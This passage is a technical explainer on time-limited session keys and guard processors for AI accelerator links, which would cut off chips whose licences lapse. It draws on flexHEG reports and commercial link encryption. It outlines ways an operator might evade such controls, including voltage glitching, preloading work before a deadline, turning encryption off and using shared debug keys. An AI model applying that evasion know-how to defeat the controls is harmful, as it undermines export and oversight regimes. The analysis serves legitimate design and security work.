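# Time-limited session keys for AI accelerator links: cutting off chips whose approval is not renewed

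## AI accelerators, guard processors and encrypted links

Time-limited session keys are a proposed way to control AI chips after they are sold. A security processor beside each chip holds the keys that encrypt the chip's data connections, but only while the chip has a current approval. An approval is a digitally signed message from a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of governments that permits operation up to a stated limit of time or use. If the approval runs out and no new one arrives, the processor erases the keys, and the chip can no longer exchange usable data with any other machine. The chip's circuits stay intact, and a later approval can bring it back into service.

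Under the proposal, a chip stops working once its renewals stop, so no inspector has to find it to disable it. This is meant to stop the use of chips that have been stolen or smuggled past export controls, chips that run old firmware with a known security hole, and chips whose approval has been withdrawn.

### The links of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100 from its Hopper generation, the B200 from the Blackwell generation that followed, and the newer Rubin GPUs. Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Huawei design competing chips.

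An accelerator depends on a host computer, whose ordinary processor (CPU) sends it programs and data and collects the results over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in hardware. Large models also need many accelerators at once. *Part II* of a three-part series on governing AI chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and DeepSeek's training of its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with about half the NVLink bandwidth. Neighbouring accelerators pass intermediate results to each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection. Traffic to the rest of the cluster goes through a network interface controller (NIC), a card that connects the server to the data centre's InfiniBand or Ethernet network.

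In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, for example, each tray holds two boards, and each board carries two Blackwell GPUs, one CPU and two NICs. NVLink cables connect the boards to nine switches in the same rack, so that all 72 GPUs can exchange data at full speed. The NICs connect the rack to other racks. NVIDIA lists the NVLink speed as 1.8 terabytes per second for a Blackwell GPU, twice that of the H100, and 3.6 terabytes per second for a Rubin GPU.

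An accelerator without these links would still have power and could finish a calculation on data already in its memory, but it could not receive new work or send out results.

### Cryptographic terms

Encryption makes it possible to cut a link without touching the cable. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. This is fast enough for heavy traffic, but the two ends first need a safe way to share the key, such as public-key encryption. Each party then has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Public-key encryption is slow, so engineers normally use it only to deliver a symmetric key, which then encrypts the traffic. A session key is a temporary symmetric key for one period of communication.

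A digital signature also relies on a key pair. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has been altered. A security processor can therefore confirm that an approval came from the regulator without storing any of the regulator's secrets.

Authenticated encryption adds a check value, or tag, to symmetrically encrypted data. The receiver recomputes the tag with the shared key and rejects the message if the tags differ, so an attacker without the key can neither read the traffic nor change it unnoticed. AES-GCM is the common algorithm. AES generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key and a counter, and the sender combines this stream with the data bit by bit. GCM then computes the tag. Hardware can generate the stream before the data arrive, which keeps the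 delay close to zero. The counter must never repeat under the same key, because one repeat can expose secret key material.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and its NVLink connections carry 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second. Encrypting all that traffic would take (900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or roughly 3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The figures below come from the same calculation for the other data paths.

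| Data path of an H100 | Bandwidth | Approximate cost of AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the host and on to the network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to nearby accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory, beside the chip | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better. Still, the estimates suggest that the overhead of encrypting the external links is acceptable, while encrypting the path to memory would add much more.

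### Guard processor, interlock and enclosure

The proposal adds three parts to an accelerator. One is the guard processor, a small security processor that monitors the accelerator and controls its link keys. Petrie and Aarne call it a "guarantee processor". It needs a reliable clock, a random number generator for making keys, and cryptographic circuits that do not leak secrets through their timing or power use. It must also reject any software update without the required signatures. A separate guard chip can be far simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets, which would help rival governments trust the same part. One suggested safeguard is to fit three guard processors from different manufacturers and have them decide by majority vote.

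The interlock is a component on the accelerator's data path. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, all data and instructions must pass through it to enter the accelerator, since control over keys achieves little if data can take another route. The interlock encrypts what leaves and decrypts what comes in, using keys that the guard processor loads. The scheme does not depend on trusting the accelerator's internal circuits, which can remain a black box. The drawback is that the interlock has to be fast enough to keep up with the link it guards.

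Placing these parts involves a trade-off between security and time. A block on the accelerator die is the hardest to tamper with. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small control processors, and a firmware update could let some of them do the job. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a purpose-built block would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, with 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use. The interlock could also be a chiplet (a separate piece of silicon in the same package) or part of the memory stacks.

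The NIC is the most promising place for a retrofit. Modern NICs contain encryption hardware and programmable processors, and data-centre operators can swap them, as Amazon does by fitting its own in its NVL72 systems. But traffic between GPUs over NVLink, and between a GPU and its host CPU, never passes through the NIC. If a rack's NICs lost their keys, the rack would be isolated from the cluster, but its 72 GPUs could still work together for anyone who could bring data in another way. Server management modules are even easier to replace, but they are not on the main data path. To disable an accelerator completely, the encryption has to cover NVLink and PCIe too, which suggests building it into the chip or placing it right beside the chip.

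The third part, the enclosure, stops an attacker from wiring around the interlock or reading out the keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows lasting traces of a break-in, which is enough where inspectors can visit. A tamper-responsive enclosure contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors whose resistance changes if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the mains power is off. If they detect tampering, the enclosure wipes the keys and permanently disables the accelerator, perhaps by setting antifuses, which are one-time switches spread across the chip. An expired approval also removes the keys but leaves the hardware unharmed.

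An enclosure can surround a chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack, and data must be encrypted wherever it crosses the enclosure's boundary. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but a single break-in exposes many accelerators, and repairs are more awkward. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. Heat is also a problem, since a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

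IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They cannot estimate the cost of breaking each device, which determines whether an attacker could unlock thousands of accelerators or only a few.

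### History of the proposal

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea of a chip that needs a renewable licence to a wide policy audience with *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The report started from the smuggling of AI chips in breach of US export controls. It proposed "operating licences", under which a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compared this with the product keys that unlock commercial software, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make the hardware secure enough.

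In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper on technical alternatives to export restrictions. Later designs borrowed its "Fixed Set" scheme, which limits the group of accelerators that can work together. Encrypted links are one way to enforce this limit, because an accelerator outside the group cannot decrypt the group's data. That April, Petrie (2024) worked out a licensing scheme for existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*.

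*Memo* (August 2024) combined these elements under the name "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. It called for a secure processor, an interlock, tamper detection and a protected clock, with rules that a group of parties could update together. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues gave a fuller account the same month in *Interim Report* (2024). They suggested that accelerators might have to install a firmware update about every three months or stop operating. They also described a periodic licence that operators could deliver by any channel, including to machines with no internet connection.

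Three reports commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, followed in April 2025. The first introduced the system and the second covered the engineering. In the third, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discussed international security, where they saw the technology's most distinctive advantages. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also included licensing among its options, along with methods for confirming a chip's location.

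The engineering report contains the closest precedent for time-limited session keys. In its protocol for setting up a cluster, guard processors exchange session keys after an outside authority approves the connections, and the approval may carry a time limit. Petrie and colleagues had separately described a periodic licence as a condition for using the accelerator at all. Neither document combines the licence and the session keys into one complete protocol, so a system that erases the link keys when a licence expires is a reconstruction from both.

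### Prototypes and commercial link encryption

Published work on the flexHEG hardware has not got far beyond early prototypes. *Memo* set the end of 2025 as the target for compelling demonstrations. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 a unit, and cautioned that it would not meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a prototype that monitors an accelerator through high-resolution power measurements. It tests the monitoring part of the proposal but not the withholding of link keys, which a power meter cannot do. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, in an essay for IFP, a think tank in Washington, still treat the combination of enclosure and guard processor as a task for a dedicated public research programme. The Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security have used existing secure hardware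 to demonstrate a related idea, leasing a confidential AI model to an untrusted customer.

Link encryption has advanced much faster, because cloud customers want it for their own reasons. NVIDIA sells it as part of "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data and model from the operator of the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways of protecting the PCIe link. In the older one, software places encrypted data in an unprotected area of the host's memory, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. The newer one encrypts traffic on the link itself, and needs support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them.

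Encryption took longer to reach NVLink. On servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of its multi-GPU mode to improve performance. Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits on the NVLink ports, but the feature did not work at first. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink disappeared in confidential mode on an eight-GPU machine and was told that a later driver would add support. Later posts in the thread confirm working eight-GPU B200 systems. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs for both the HGX B200 and the HGX B300.

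That post advertises 98% of normal performance, but its benchmark table shows that confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load, for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 hardware. These are NVIDIA's own measurements. They cover running a model, not training it, and include all the overhead of confidential mode, not only that of the links. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would consider an extra cost of 1 to 2% significant in ordinary circumstances, and 5% where regulation required it.

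NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends encryption to the whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, along with the entire NVLink network. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production, so encryption at NVLink speed, the most demanding part of the proposal, is a commercial product.

These products do not link keys to approvals. NVIDIA says a GPU's identity and configuration are typically checked once, at start-up, whereas a time-limited key would need repeated approval. An outside body could not easily add that requirement, because the GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It would need NVIDIA's cooperation or its own interlock on the data path.

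## How an expiring session key cuts off an accelerator

A session key is a string of bits that encrypts traffic just as well after its deadline as before. For a key to expire, some device has to erase it, or the devices at the other end have to stop accepting it. In the proposal, the guard processor erases the keys of its own accelerator. Whether this cuts the accelerator off depends on how the keys reach the links, whether copies exist elsewhere, and what the accelerator can still do without the keys.

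### Encrypted cluster formation

The closest thing to a published protocol is what Petrie and Aarne call "encrypted cluster formation". It sets up the links between a group of accelerators before a job starts, in seven steps:

1. A declaration lists which devices may send data to which. Every device has a unique ID.
2. Each guard processor reads the declaration and picks out the devices that its own accelerator has to send to.
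3. It obtains the public keys of those devices. Either it requests them from an outside governance system, together with permission to send, or it looks them up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts this session key with the public key of each approved destination and sends each destination its copy.
6. Each destination decrypts the session key with its own private key. It can also check that the sender has approval.
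7. It loads the session key into the decryption circuit on its incoming path.

When the guard processor requests permission, the governance system replies with a certificate and the public keys, and the permission may have a limit on bandwidth or time. If the guard processor uses the local table instead, no outside body takes part and no permission can expire. The manufacturer would normally supply that table. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory could publish its own table, so that anyone could compare them.

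Suppose accelerator A sends data to B and C. A's guard processor makes one key, K_A, and delivers it to both. B and C each have their own key for the data they send, so the traffic between A and B uses two keys, one in each direction. Petrie and Aarne chose one key per sender because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators, and this way the sender encrypts it only once. If all 72 GPUs in a rack sent data to each other, the rack would need 72 keys, compared with 2,556 (72 × 71 / 2) if each pair had its own key.

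The drawback is that everyone who can read A's traffic can also forge it, since symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. An attacker who breaks into B can send C false data in A's name. Petrie and Aarne propose that A occasionally sign a digest of its past traffic with its private key, which B does not have. C could then detect the forgery, but only after receiving the false data.

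Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, for example adding up results from many accelerators. They cannot do this on encrypted data, so such a switch would need its own guard processor and keys.

### From loading a key to erasing it

Petrie and Aarne do not describe what a guard processor should do when the time limit arrives. Ordinary encrypted links also have to replace their keys, however, and the standards for them supply most of the missing parts. The following sequence is a reconstruction on that basis:

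1. The guard processor checks that the approval has a valid signature, applies to this device and still has time left.
2. It loads the session keys and sets a deadline for them no later than the end of the approval.
3. Some time before the deadline, it requests a renewal. If a valid one arrives, it sets a later deadline and replaces the keys while traffic continues.
4. If no renewal arrives by the deadline, and any grace period has also run out, it erases every link key, incoming and outgoing, and makes no new ones.

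IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting internet traffic (Kent and Seo, 2005, *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol*), already allows a warning before the cut-off, because a connection can have both a soft limit and a hard limit. In DPDK, a software library for processing network packets at high speed, reaching the soft limit triggers a notification, and operations start to fail at the hard limit. Network equipment shows administrators the same stages. F5's *IPsec Security Association* lists a connection as "larval" during set-up, "mature" when in use and "dying" when it is about to be deleted, and gives an example with a hard lifetime of 24,158 seconds, or nearly seven hours. For an accelerator, the soft limit would be the time to request a renewal, and the hard limit would be the time to erase the keys.

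DPDK sets its limits in packets and bytes, which a guard processor could count without a clock. But a data limit can't ensure that a key expires by a given date, because an operator can make the allowance last longer by sending less data. At the full NVLink speed of an H100, 900 gigabytes per second, a day's traffic is about 78 petabytes. At a tenth of that speed, the same allowance would last ten days, and an operator who switched the chip off could save it for years.

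### Replacing keys without dropping traffic

The standards for PCIe and for Compute Express Link (CXL), a related connection between processors, accelerators and memory, both include link encryption called IDE, for "integrity and data encryption". Before two devices encrypt a link, they perform a security handshake called SPDM. The industry association DMTF maintains SPDM in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), and ISO/IEC has also published it as an international standard, as part of *Information technology* (2026).

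*Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes CXL's handshake. One side sends a random number, and the device signs it with its private key to prove its identity. The device also sends signed measurements of its state. The two sides then open a secure session to deliver the link keys. They can keep this session open and later use it to replace both the link keys and the session's own keys.

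PCIe allows this replacement because a link can hold two sets of keys at once. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM* documents the commands for loading a key, starting a key set and stopping a key set in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security processor. The controlling device loads the new key into the idle set at both ends while traffic continues under the old key. It starts the new set at the receiver first, so that the receiver is ready when the sender switches. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design tools, each encrypted packet has a prefix that identifies the data stream and the key set. The receiver can therefore decrypt the last packets under the old key and the first ones under the new key. Once the old packets have arrived, the controlling device stops the old set.

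CXL's memory and cache traffic has no such label. It travels in small fixed-size units called flits, and one authentication tag covers a group of them. The CXL Consortium explains that all the flits under one tag must use the same key, so the two ends can change keys only at the boundary between groups. If the sender needs to switch sooner, it can close a group early.

SPDM also has an optional heartbeat, in which the two devices agree on an interval for regular messages and close the session if the messages stop for too long. This resembles a time-limited approval, but a heartbeat confirms only that the other device is still responding. A host computer could send heartbeats indefinitely without any approver's consent, so a guard processor would have to tie its keys to signed approvals instead.

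The guard processor should handle key replacement separately from the end of an approval. Engineers replace keys routinely to limit how much traffic a stolen key would expose, and might do so every hour under an approval that lasts three months. Faults also force key changes. In CXL, if a tag fails its check, the receiver drops all further encrypted traffic until the link resets, and the reset clears the keys. If every key change required a new approval, a noisy cable could put an accelerator out of service until the approver replied.

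| Event | Action of the guard processor | How traffic resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Routine replacement | Loads a new key, switches to it and erases the old one | Traffic does not stop |
| Link fault or reset | Clears the keys of the affected link | New keys under the existing approval |
| Lapse | Erases the keys of all links and makes no new ones | A new approval, followed by new keys |

CXL's encryption is not designed to prevent denial of service, which Makaram and Harriman list as out of scope. Someone with access to the cables could therefore stop an approved accelerator by repeatedly corrupting its traffic.

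### Why a restarted link needs a fresh key

A guard processor must not keep the old key in storage and load it again when the link restarts. Doing so could break the AES-GCM rule against repeating a counter under the same key. The number that has to differ from one message to the next is called the nonce. If P is the message, S the stream of bits generated from the key and the nonce, and C the encrypted result, then C = P ⊕ S, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If the sender uses the same key and nonce for two messages, S is the same for both, and anyone who records the traffic can cancel it out:

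C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper who knows or can guess one can recover the other. Reusing the nonce also weakens the authentication tags. GCM computes each tag with a secret number derived from the key, and hides the result under a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. Two tags with the same mask give the attacker an equation for the secret number, and solving it lets the attacker forge messages that the receiver will accept.

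In CXL, the nonce contains a 64-bit counter that goes up by one for every tag. The two ends set a starting value when they exchange keys, then each keeps its own count, so the counter never has to cross the link. A restart resets the count, so if the old key were still in place, the sender would repeat the same nonces. The guard processor could save the count in permanent memory, but a sudden power failure might lose the latest value. A new random key is safer because reusing a nonce with a different key is harmless.

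In normal operation, the counter would take more than 580 years to run out, even at a billion tags per second. The expiry date of a session key is therefore a policy decision rather than a requirement of the cipher.

Using one key per sender creates another risk of repeating a nonce. If A kept separate counters for B and C, both starting from zero, it would encrypt different messages under the same key and nonce. To avoid this, A would have to use a single counter for everything it sends, or include the destination's ID in the nonce. With a single counter, B would see gaps wherever A had sent something to C, so A would also have to send the nonce with the data.

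### Does losing the keys stop the accelerator?

The cut-off relies on four assumptions: an accelerator cannot do useful work without its links, every link needs a key, only the guard processor can supply the keys, and the guard processor erases them on time. Each assumption holds only under certain conditions.

An accelerator in a large training job nearly always needs its links, because it exchanges results with other accelerators at every step. Without keys, the job stops at the next exchange. Running a finished model also requires a link, because the host computer sends the accelerator a stream of commands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this traffic on a B200 with NVIDIA's link encryption switched on. In its synthetic test, producing the next token for a batch of eight requests took about 181 separate commands.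 When the software bundled them into a single command, called a CUDA graph, the GPU completed the whole step in about 2.6 milliseconds. If the keys disappeared during such a step, the GPU could finish it but would receive no command for the next one.

An operator who knew the deadline could load a model and a large batch of questions onto a GPU just beforehand, and the GPU would keep producing answers after its links shut off. A GPU program can run a loop for hours on a single command, and a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with 229 billion parameters, which takes up about 115 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The answers would be stuck in the GPU's memory unless the operator later obtained a renewal, which would restore the links and allow the operator to retrieve them.

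To prevent this, the guard processor could clear the accelerator's memory before loading new keys. Petrie and Aarne use a similar precaution in their scheme for counting a job's total operations, which begins by switching off each accelerator long enough for it to lose its stored data.

A different design would stop the calculation itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data. Each block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. The circuit works only while the allowance is above zero, so work on data already in the chip's memory would stop too, even if the links were still working. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take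 up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, but they have to be built into the chip from the start, whereas an interlock can sit outside it.

**Every link needs a key.** A guard processor in the network card does not isolate the accelerator, because NVLink and host traffic bypass it. After approval lapses, the operator could bring in data on disks, since each tray of an NVL72 has eight drive slots. The rack also has a separate front-end network that connects it to the internet and to stored data, so replacing only the cards for the cluster network would not isolate it. Even a management connection too slow for training could carry a language model's questions and answers, which are only a few kilobytes of text.

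The effect of a lapse also depends on how many accelerators the enclosure holds. Both *Part II* and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allow several accelerators to share one guard processor. If the links inside the enclosure were unencrypted, a lapse would cut the group off from the outside, but its members could still communicate with each other. Petrie and Aarne also describe a less demanding scheme that authenticates only a random sample of the traffic. It could detect tampering, but the data would be unencrypted, so it would stay readable after the guard processor had erased its keys.

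Existing link encryption can be turned off. The CXL Consortium describes encryption as optional, and a device that needs it has to check that it is running and leave its secure mode if it stops. CXL also encrypts its two kinds of traffic independently, so one can be protected while the other is not. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid turned confidential mode on and off by changing a GPU setting. These arrangements suit customers who want to protect their own data and have no reason to turn the protection off, but an operator whose accelerator's approval had lapsed would have a strong reason to do so. An interlock for governance would therefore need to block all data when it has no key, rather than send it unencrypted.

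Encrypting all of a chip's traffic slows it down. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) called the overhead of passing all of that traffic through a guard processor an open engineering question that the literature had not addressed. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, published measurements for encryption built into the GPU. With well-configured software, it reduced throughput by 1 to 3% when running models. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, which they attribute entirely to the encrypted exchanges between the GPUs.

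The training figure is well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would accept under regulation, but below the 20% they thought possible with support at the highest level. Asad and Grunseid measured it on a single server and did not measure traffic between servers. Still, if a developer already encrypted the links, a guard processor that relied on this hardware would not add the same overhead again. Security rules may lead developers to encrypt these links. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires encryption of all data on chip-to-chip links, including NVLink, for accelerators in the protected areas that hold model weights.

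**Only the guard processor can supply keys.** Today the keys often come from the host's side of the link. *PCI/IDE*, Williams's change to the Linux operating system, has Linux set up the encrypted stream and leaves a driver for the platform's security manager to program the keys. A data centre's operator chooses the host and its software, so if the link accepted any key from that side, the operator could load new keys after a lapse and keep using the accelerator.

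NVIDIA's GPUs come closer to what the proposal needs. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after checks on its identity and software have succeeded. An approval could become one more condition, but the encryption circuits would have to accept keys only from the guard processor, even for repairs. The CXL Consortium notes that test equipment cannot display encrypted traffic without the key, and that one solution is to agree on a set of debugging keys in advance. If a debugging key worked on every accelerator, it would also work on those whose approval had lapsed.

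**The guard processor is responsible for erasing the keys on time.** It needs a trustworthy measure of time to do this, but that alone does not ensure erasure. If the guard processor crashes or an attacker cuts its power after it has loaded a key into the interlock, the interlock keeps the key and continues to encrypt. Ansari describes the guard processor as a single point of failure, and this failure would help the attacker.

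The interlock could have its own short countdown, which the guard processor resets every few seconds, and clear its keys if the count reaches zero. Petrie calls this principle a "deadman's switch" and uses it because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location without an internet connection. With the countdown, a guard processor crash would cut off the accelerator, which is safer for the approver but more troublesome for an honest operator.

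### The keys that other accelerators hold

So far only the lapsed accelerator has erased anything. Each of its peers still has a copy of its key from cluster formation. If A lapses, B and C can still decrypt anything encrypted with K_A. A also had copies of K_B and K_C, and B and C are still using those keys to communicate with each other.

If A's guard processor works properly, none of this matters, because A has lost all its copies of the keys. But if an attacker extracted the keys from A before the deadline, the attacker could keep reading everything B and C send and forge messages from all three. B and C must therefore erase K_A, replace their own keys and leave A out when they distribute the new ones.

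B and C would need to know when to erase K_A. In the cluster formation protocol, a destination can check the sender's approval certificate before it accepts a key. If the certificate contains an end date, B and C can set their own deadline for erasing K_A, without waiting for a message that A's approval has lapsed. The cut-off then no longer depends on A alone. Even if an attacker has disabled A's guard processor, A's honest peers will stop accepting its data unless A can show them a renewal.

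Changing keys immediately takes many public-key operations in a large group. If approval lapses for one of 72 fully connected GPUs, each of the other 71 has to make a new key and encrypt it for 70 others, a total of 4,970 public-key operations. For a fully connected cluster of 16,000, the total would be about 256 million, or 16,000 for each guard processor. With separate keys for each pair, the peers would only have to delete the keys they shared with the lapsed GPU, but they would have to encrypt a message separately for each recipient.

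Replacing keys on a regular schedule would avoid most of the extra work. If all the accelerators replace their keys every hour anyway, they can leave out any accelerator whose approval has lapsed when they next do so. Any keys stolen from it then become useless for reading new traffic within the hour, or sooner if approvals end just before a scheduled replacement.

This protection works only if some peers are uncompromised. An attacker who controls the guard processors of an entire cluster can make them all ignore the deadline.

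### Approvals that supply part of the key

In the sequence described so far, the guard processor already has everything it needs to make a session key. It checks the approval's signature and date only to decide whether it may make one. An attacker might be able to skip this check with a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply that makes a processor carry out an instruction wrongly. A single well-timed glitch can make a failed check pass. Petrie and Aarne describe such attacks on the signature check that devices perform when they start up.

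The approval could instead contain a secret that the guard processor needs to compute the next key. *Tessera* (2026) uses a related method to protect AI models on small devices. A developer encrypts a model with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key with the public key of one particular device. The device's private key is stored in fuses on the chip, where only a secure part of the processor can reach it. A device that has not received the model's key cannot decrypt the model, even if it skips a check. The message carrying the encrypted key also contains a fingerprint of the permitted application, but the secure part of the processor still enforces that restriction through a yes-or-no decision when it loads the model.

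No published design applies this to link keys, but it could work as follows. For each approval period, the approver chooses a random secret s and sends it to every approved accelerator in the cluster, encrypted separately with each one's public key. To set up its outgoing traffic, A's guard processor chooses its own random number r and sends it to B and C, again encrypted. All three then compute

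K_A = KDF(s, r)

where KDF is a key-derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a key in such a way that nobody can work out the result without having both. In the next period the approver issues a new s. An accelerator without a renewal does not receive it, and can neither compute its peers' new keys nor produce traffic that they will accept. Glitching the date check would not help, because the missing secret is not in the chip.

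The receivers must also use s. If A computed K_A alone and sent B and C the finished key, they could not tell whether A had used the approver's secret or made up a key at random. A manipulated guard processor could then do without the approval. The random number r keeps the approver from reading the cluster's traffic. If the key depended only on s, the approver could decrypt all of it, which would be unacceptable to most developers and to any rival government. The approver still has to sign the message, since anyone can encrypt with a public key and could otherwise send the accelerators a false secret to disrupt them.

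The two designs have different weaknesses. A signed approval without key material contains nothing secret, so the approver can publish it, and a single message can cover thousands of accelerators. Petrie points out that a chip that only checks signatures needs to store only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. To resist glitching, he proposes repeating the check in thousands of places at random times, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them. If the approval includes key material, one point of control can resist a glitch, but the approver has to prepare a separate message for each accelerator. A leak is also more serious, because if one compromised device reveals s, lapsed accelerators can use it to rejoin the cluster until the period ends, unless their peers also check for a valid signed approval.

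The secret also does not remove the need to erase keys on time. A guard processor that keeps the current key past the deadline can still use it with any peer that does the same. If an offline site receives six months of secrets in advance, the chip holds them all from the first day, and only the guard processor's clock prevents their early use. If an attacker controls every guard processor in a cluster, the accelerators can agree on their own keys without the approver's secret.

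## What makes a renewal valid, online and offline

An approval reaches the guard processor as a file, usually through the operator's own computers or on a drive carried into the building. The operator may have reasons to alter the file, copy it or save it for later. The guard processor cannot check where the file has been, so it must decide whether to extend the life of the session keys using only the file's contents and its own memory.

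### The fields of an approval

Most of the necessary fields appear in a design for "offline licensing", the usual name for schemes in which a chip stops working without a current licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the design for existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds a minimum firmware version to the fields.

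| Field | What the guard processor checks | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | It matches this accelerator | Running many accelerators on one approval |
| Serial number | It is higher than any number accepted before | Using one approval repeatedly |
| Limit of time or use | It is plausible and still has something left | Running indefinitely |
| Minimum firmware version | The installed version is at least as new | Keeping firmware with a known flaw |
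| Signatures | They match the approvers' public keys | Forging or altering an approval |

The device identity must be unique and very hard to change. A chip that lacks one could generate a random identity and store it in secure memory. The owner must be able to read the identity because an application for approval has to include it.

Each new approval issued to a device has a higher serial number than the last, and the guard processor stores the highest number it has accepted. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a rule under which a chip rejects any number lower than the last one used. Taken literally, this rule would let the chip accept the last approval again, so it must also reject an equal number, as it does in Petrie's design. A device can skip a missing approval, moving from 6 to 8 if approval 7 is lost, but it will then refuse 7 if it arrives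 later.

The limit can be a date or an amount of use, which a chip could measure by its running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data transfers. Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Every AI chip can count them, and they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write regulations around. He only wanted to switch chips on or off, so he did not need a measure that distinguishes between kinds of work.

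The minimum firmware version lets the approver compel updates. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 11 and the manufacturer releases version 12. If updates are voluntary, an operator who benefits from the flaw can keep version 11. But if every new approval requires at least version 12, the operator has to update before the current approval ends, or the accelerator's approval lapses. The guard processor must also prevent the operator from returning to version 11 after the renewal. Many chips already have "rollback protection" for this, which stores the lowest permitted version in secure memory and only allows that number to increase.

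This method relies on the old firmware to compare the version numbers. If the flaw in version 11 lets an operator bypass the approval check itself, raising the minimum will not help.

Each signature must cover all the other fields together. Otherwise someone could change the date or attach a valid signature to another device's approval. If several approvers must sign, the guard processor must check that they are different approvers. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for firmware updates that would work equally well here. The device computes a digest of the file, ignores signers who are not on its list, and counts each remaining signer only once. It accepts the file as soon as it has enough valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne recommend signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer.

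The device also needs an authentic copy of each approver's public key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the key is part of the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature protects it. A firmware update can replace the key if someone steals the matching private key, but the manufacturer could also replace it without the regulator's consent. His 2025 design builds the key into the circuit. This reduces the risk of accidental or deliberate misconfiguration, but nobody can change the key after such a theft.

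### The 2024 offline-licensing design

Petrie looked for the simplest licensing scheme that chips already on sale could run after a firmware update. It had to disturb approved owners as little as possible, make chips as hard as possible to use without approval, be ready within a year, and allow an easy switch to something more secure. The paper describes a design rather than a working system, and the design does not depend on any particular make of chip.

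In his example, a licence allows one chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, just under a week of continuous operation at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The file contains this allowance, the device ID, a licence ID that serves as the serial number, and the regulator's signature. The chip handles it as follows:

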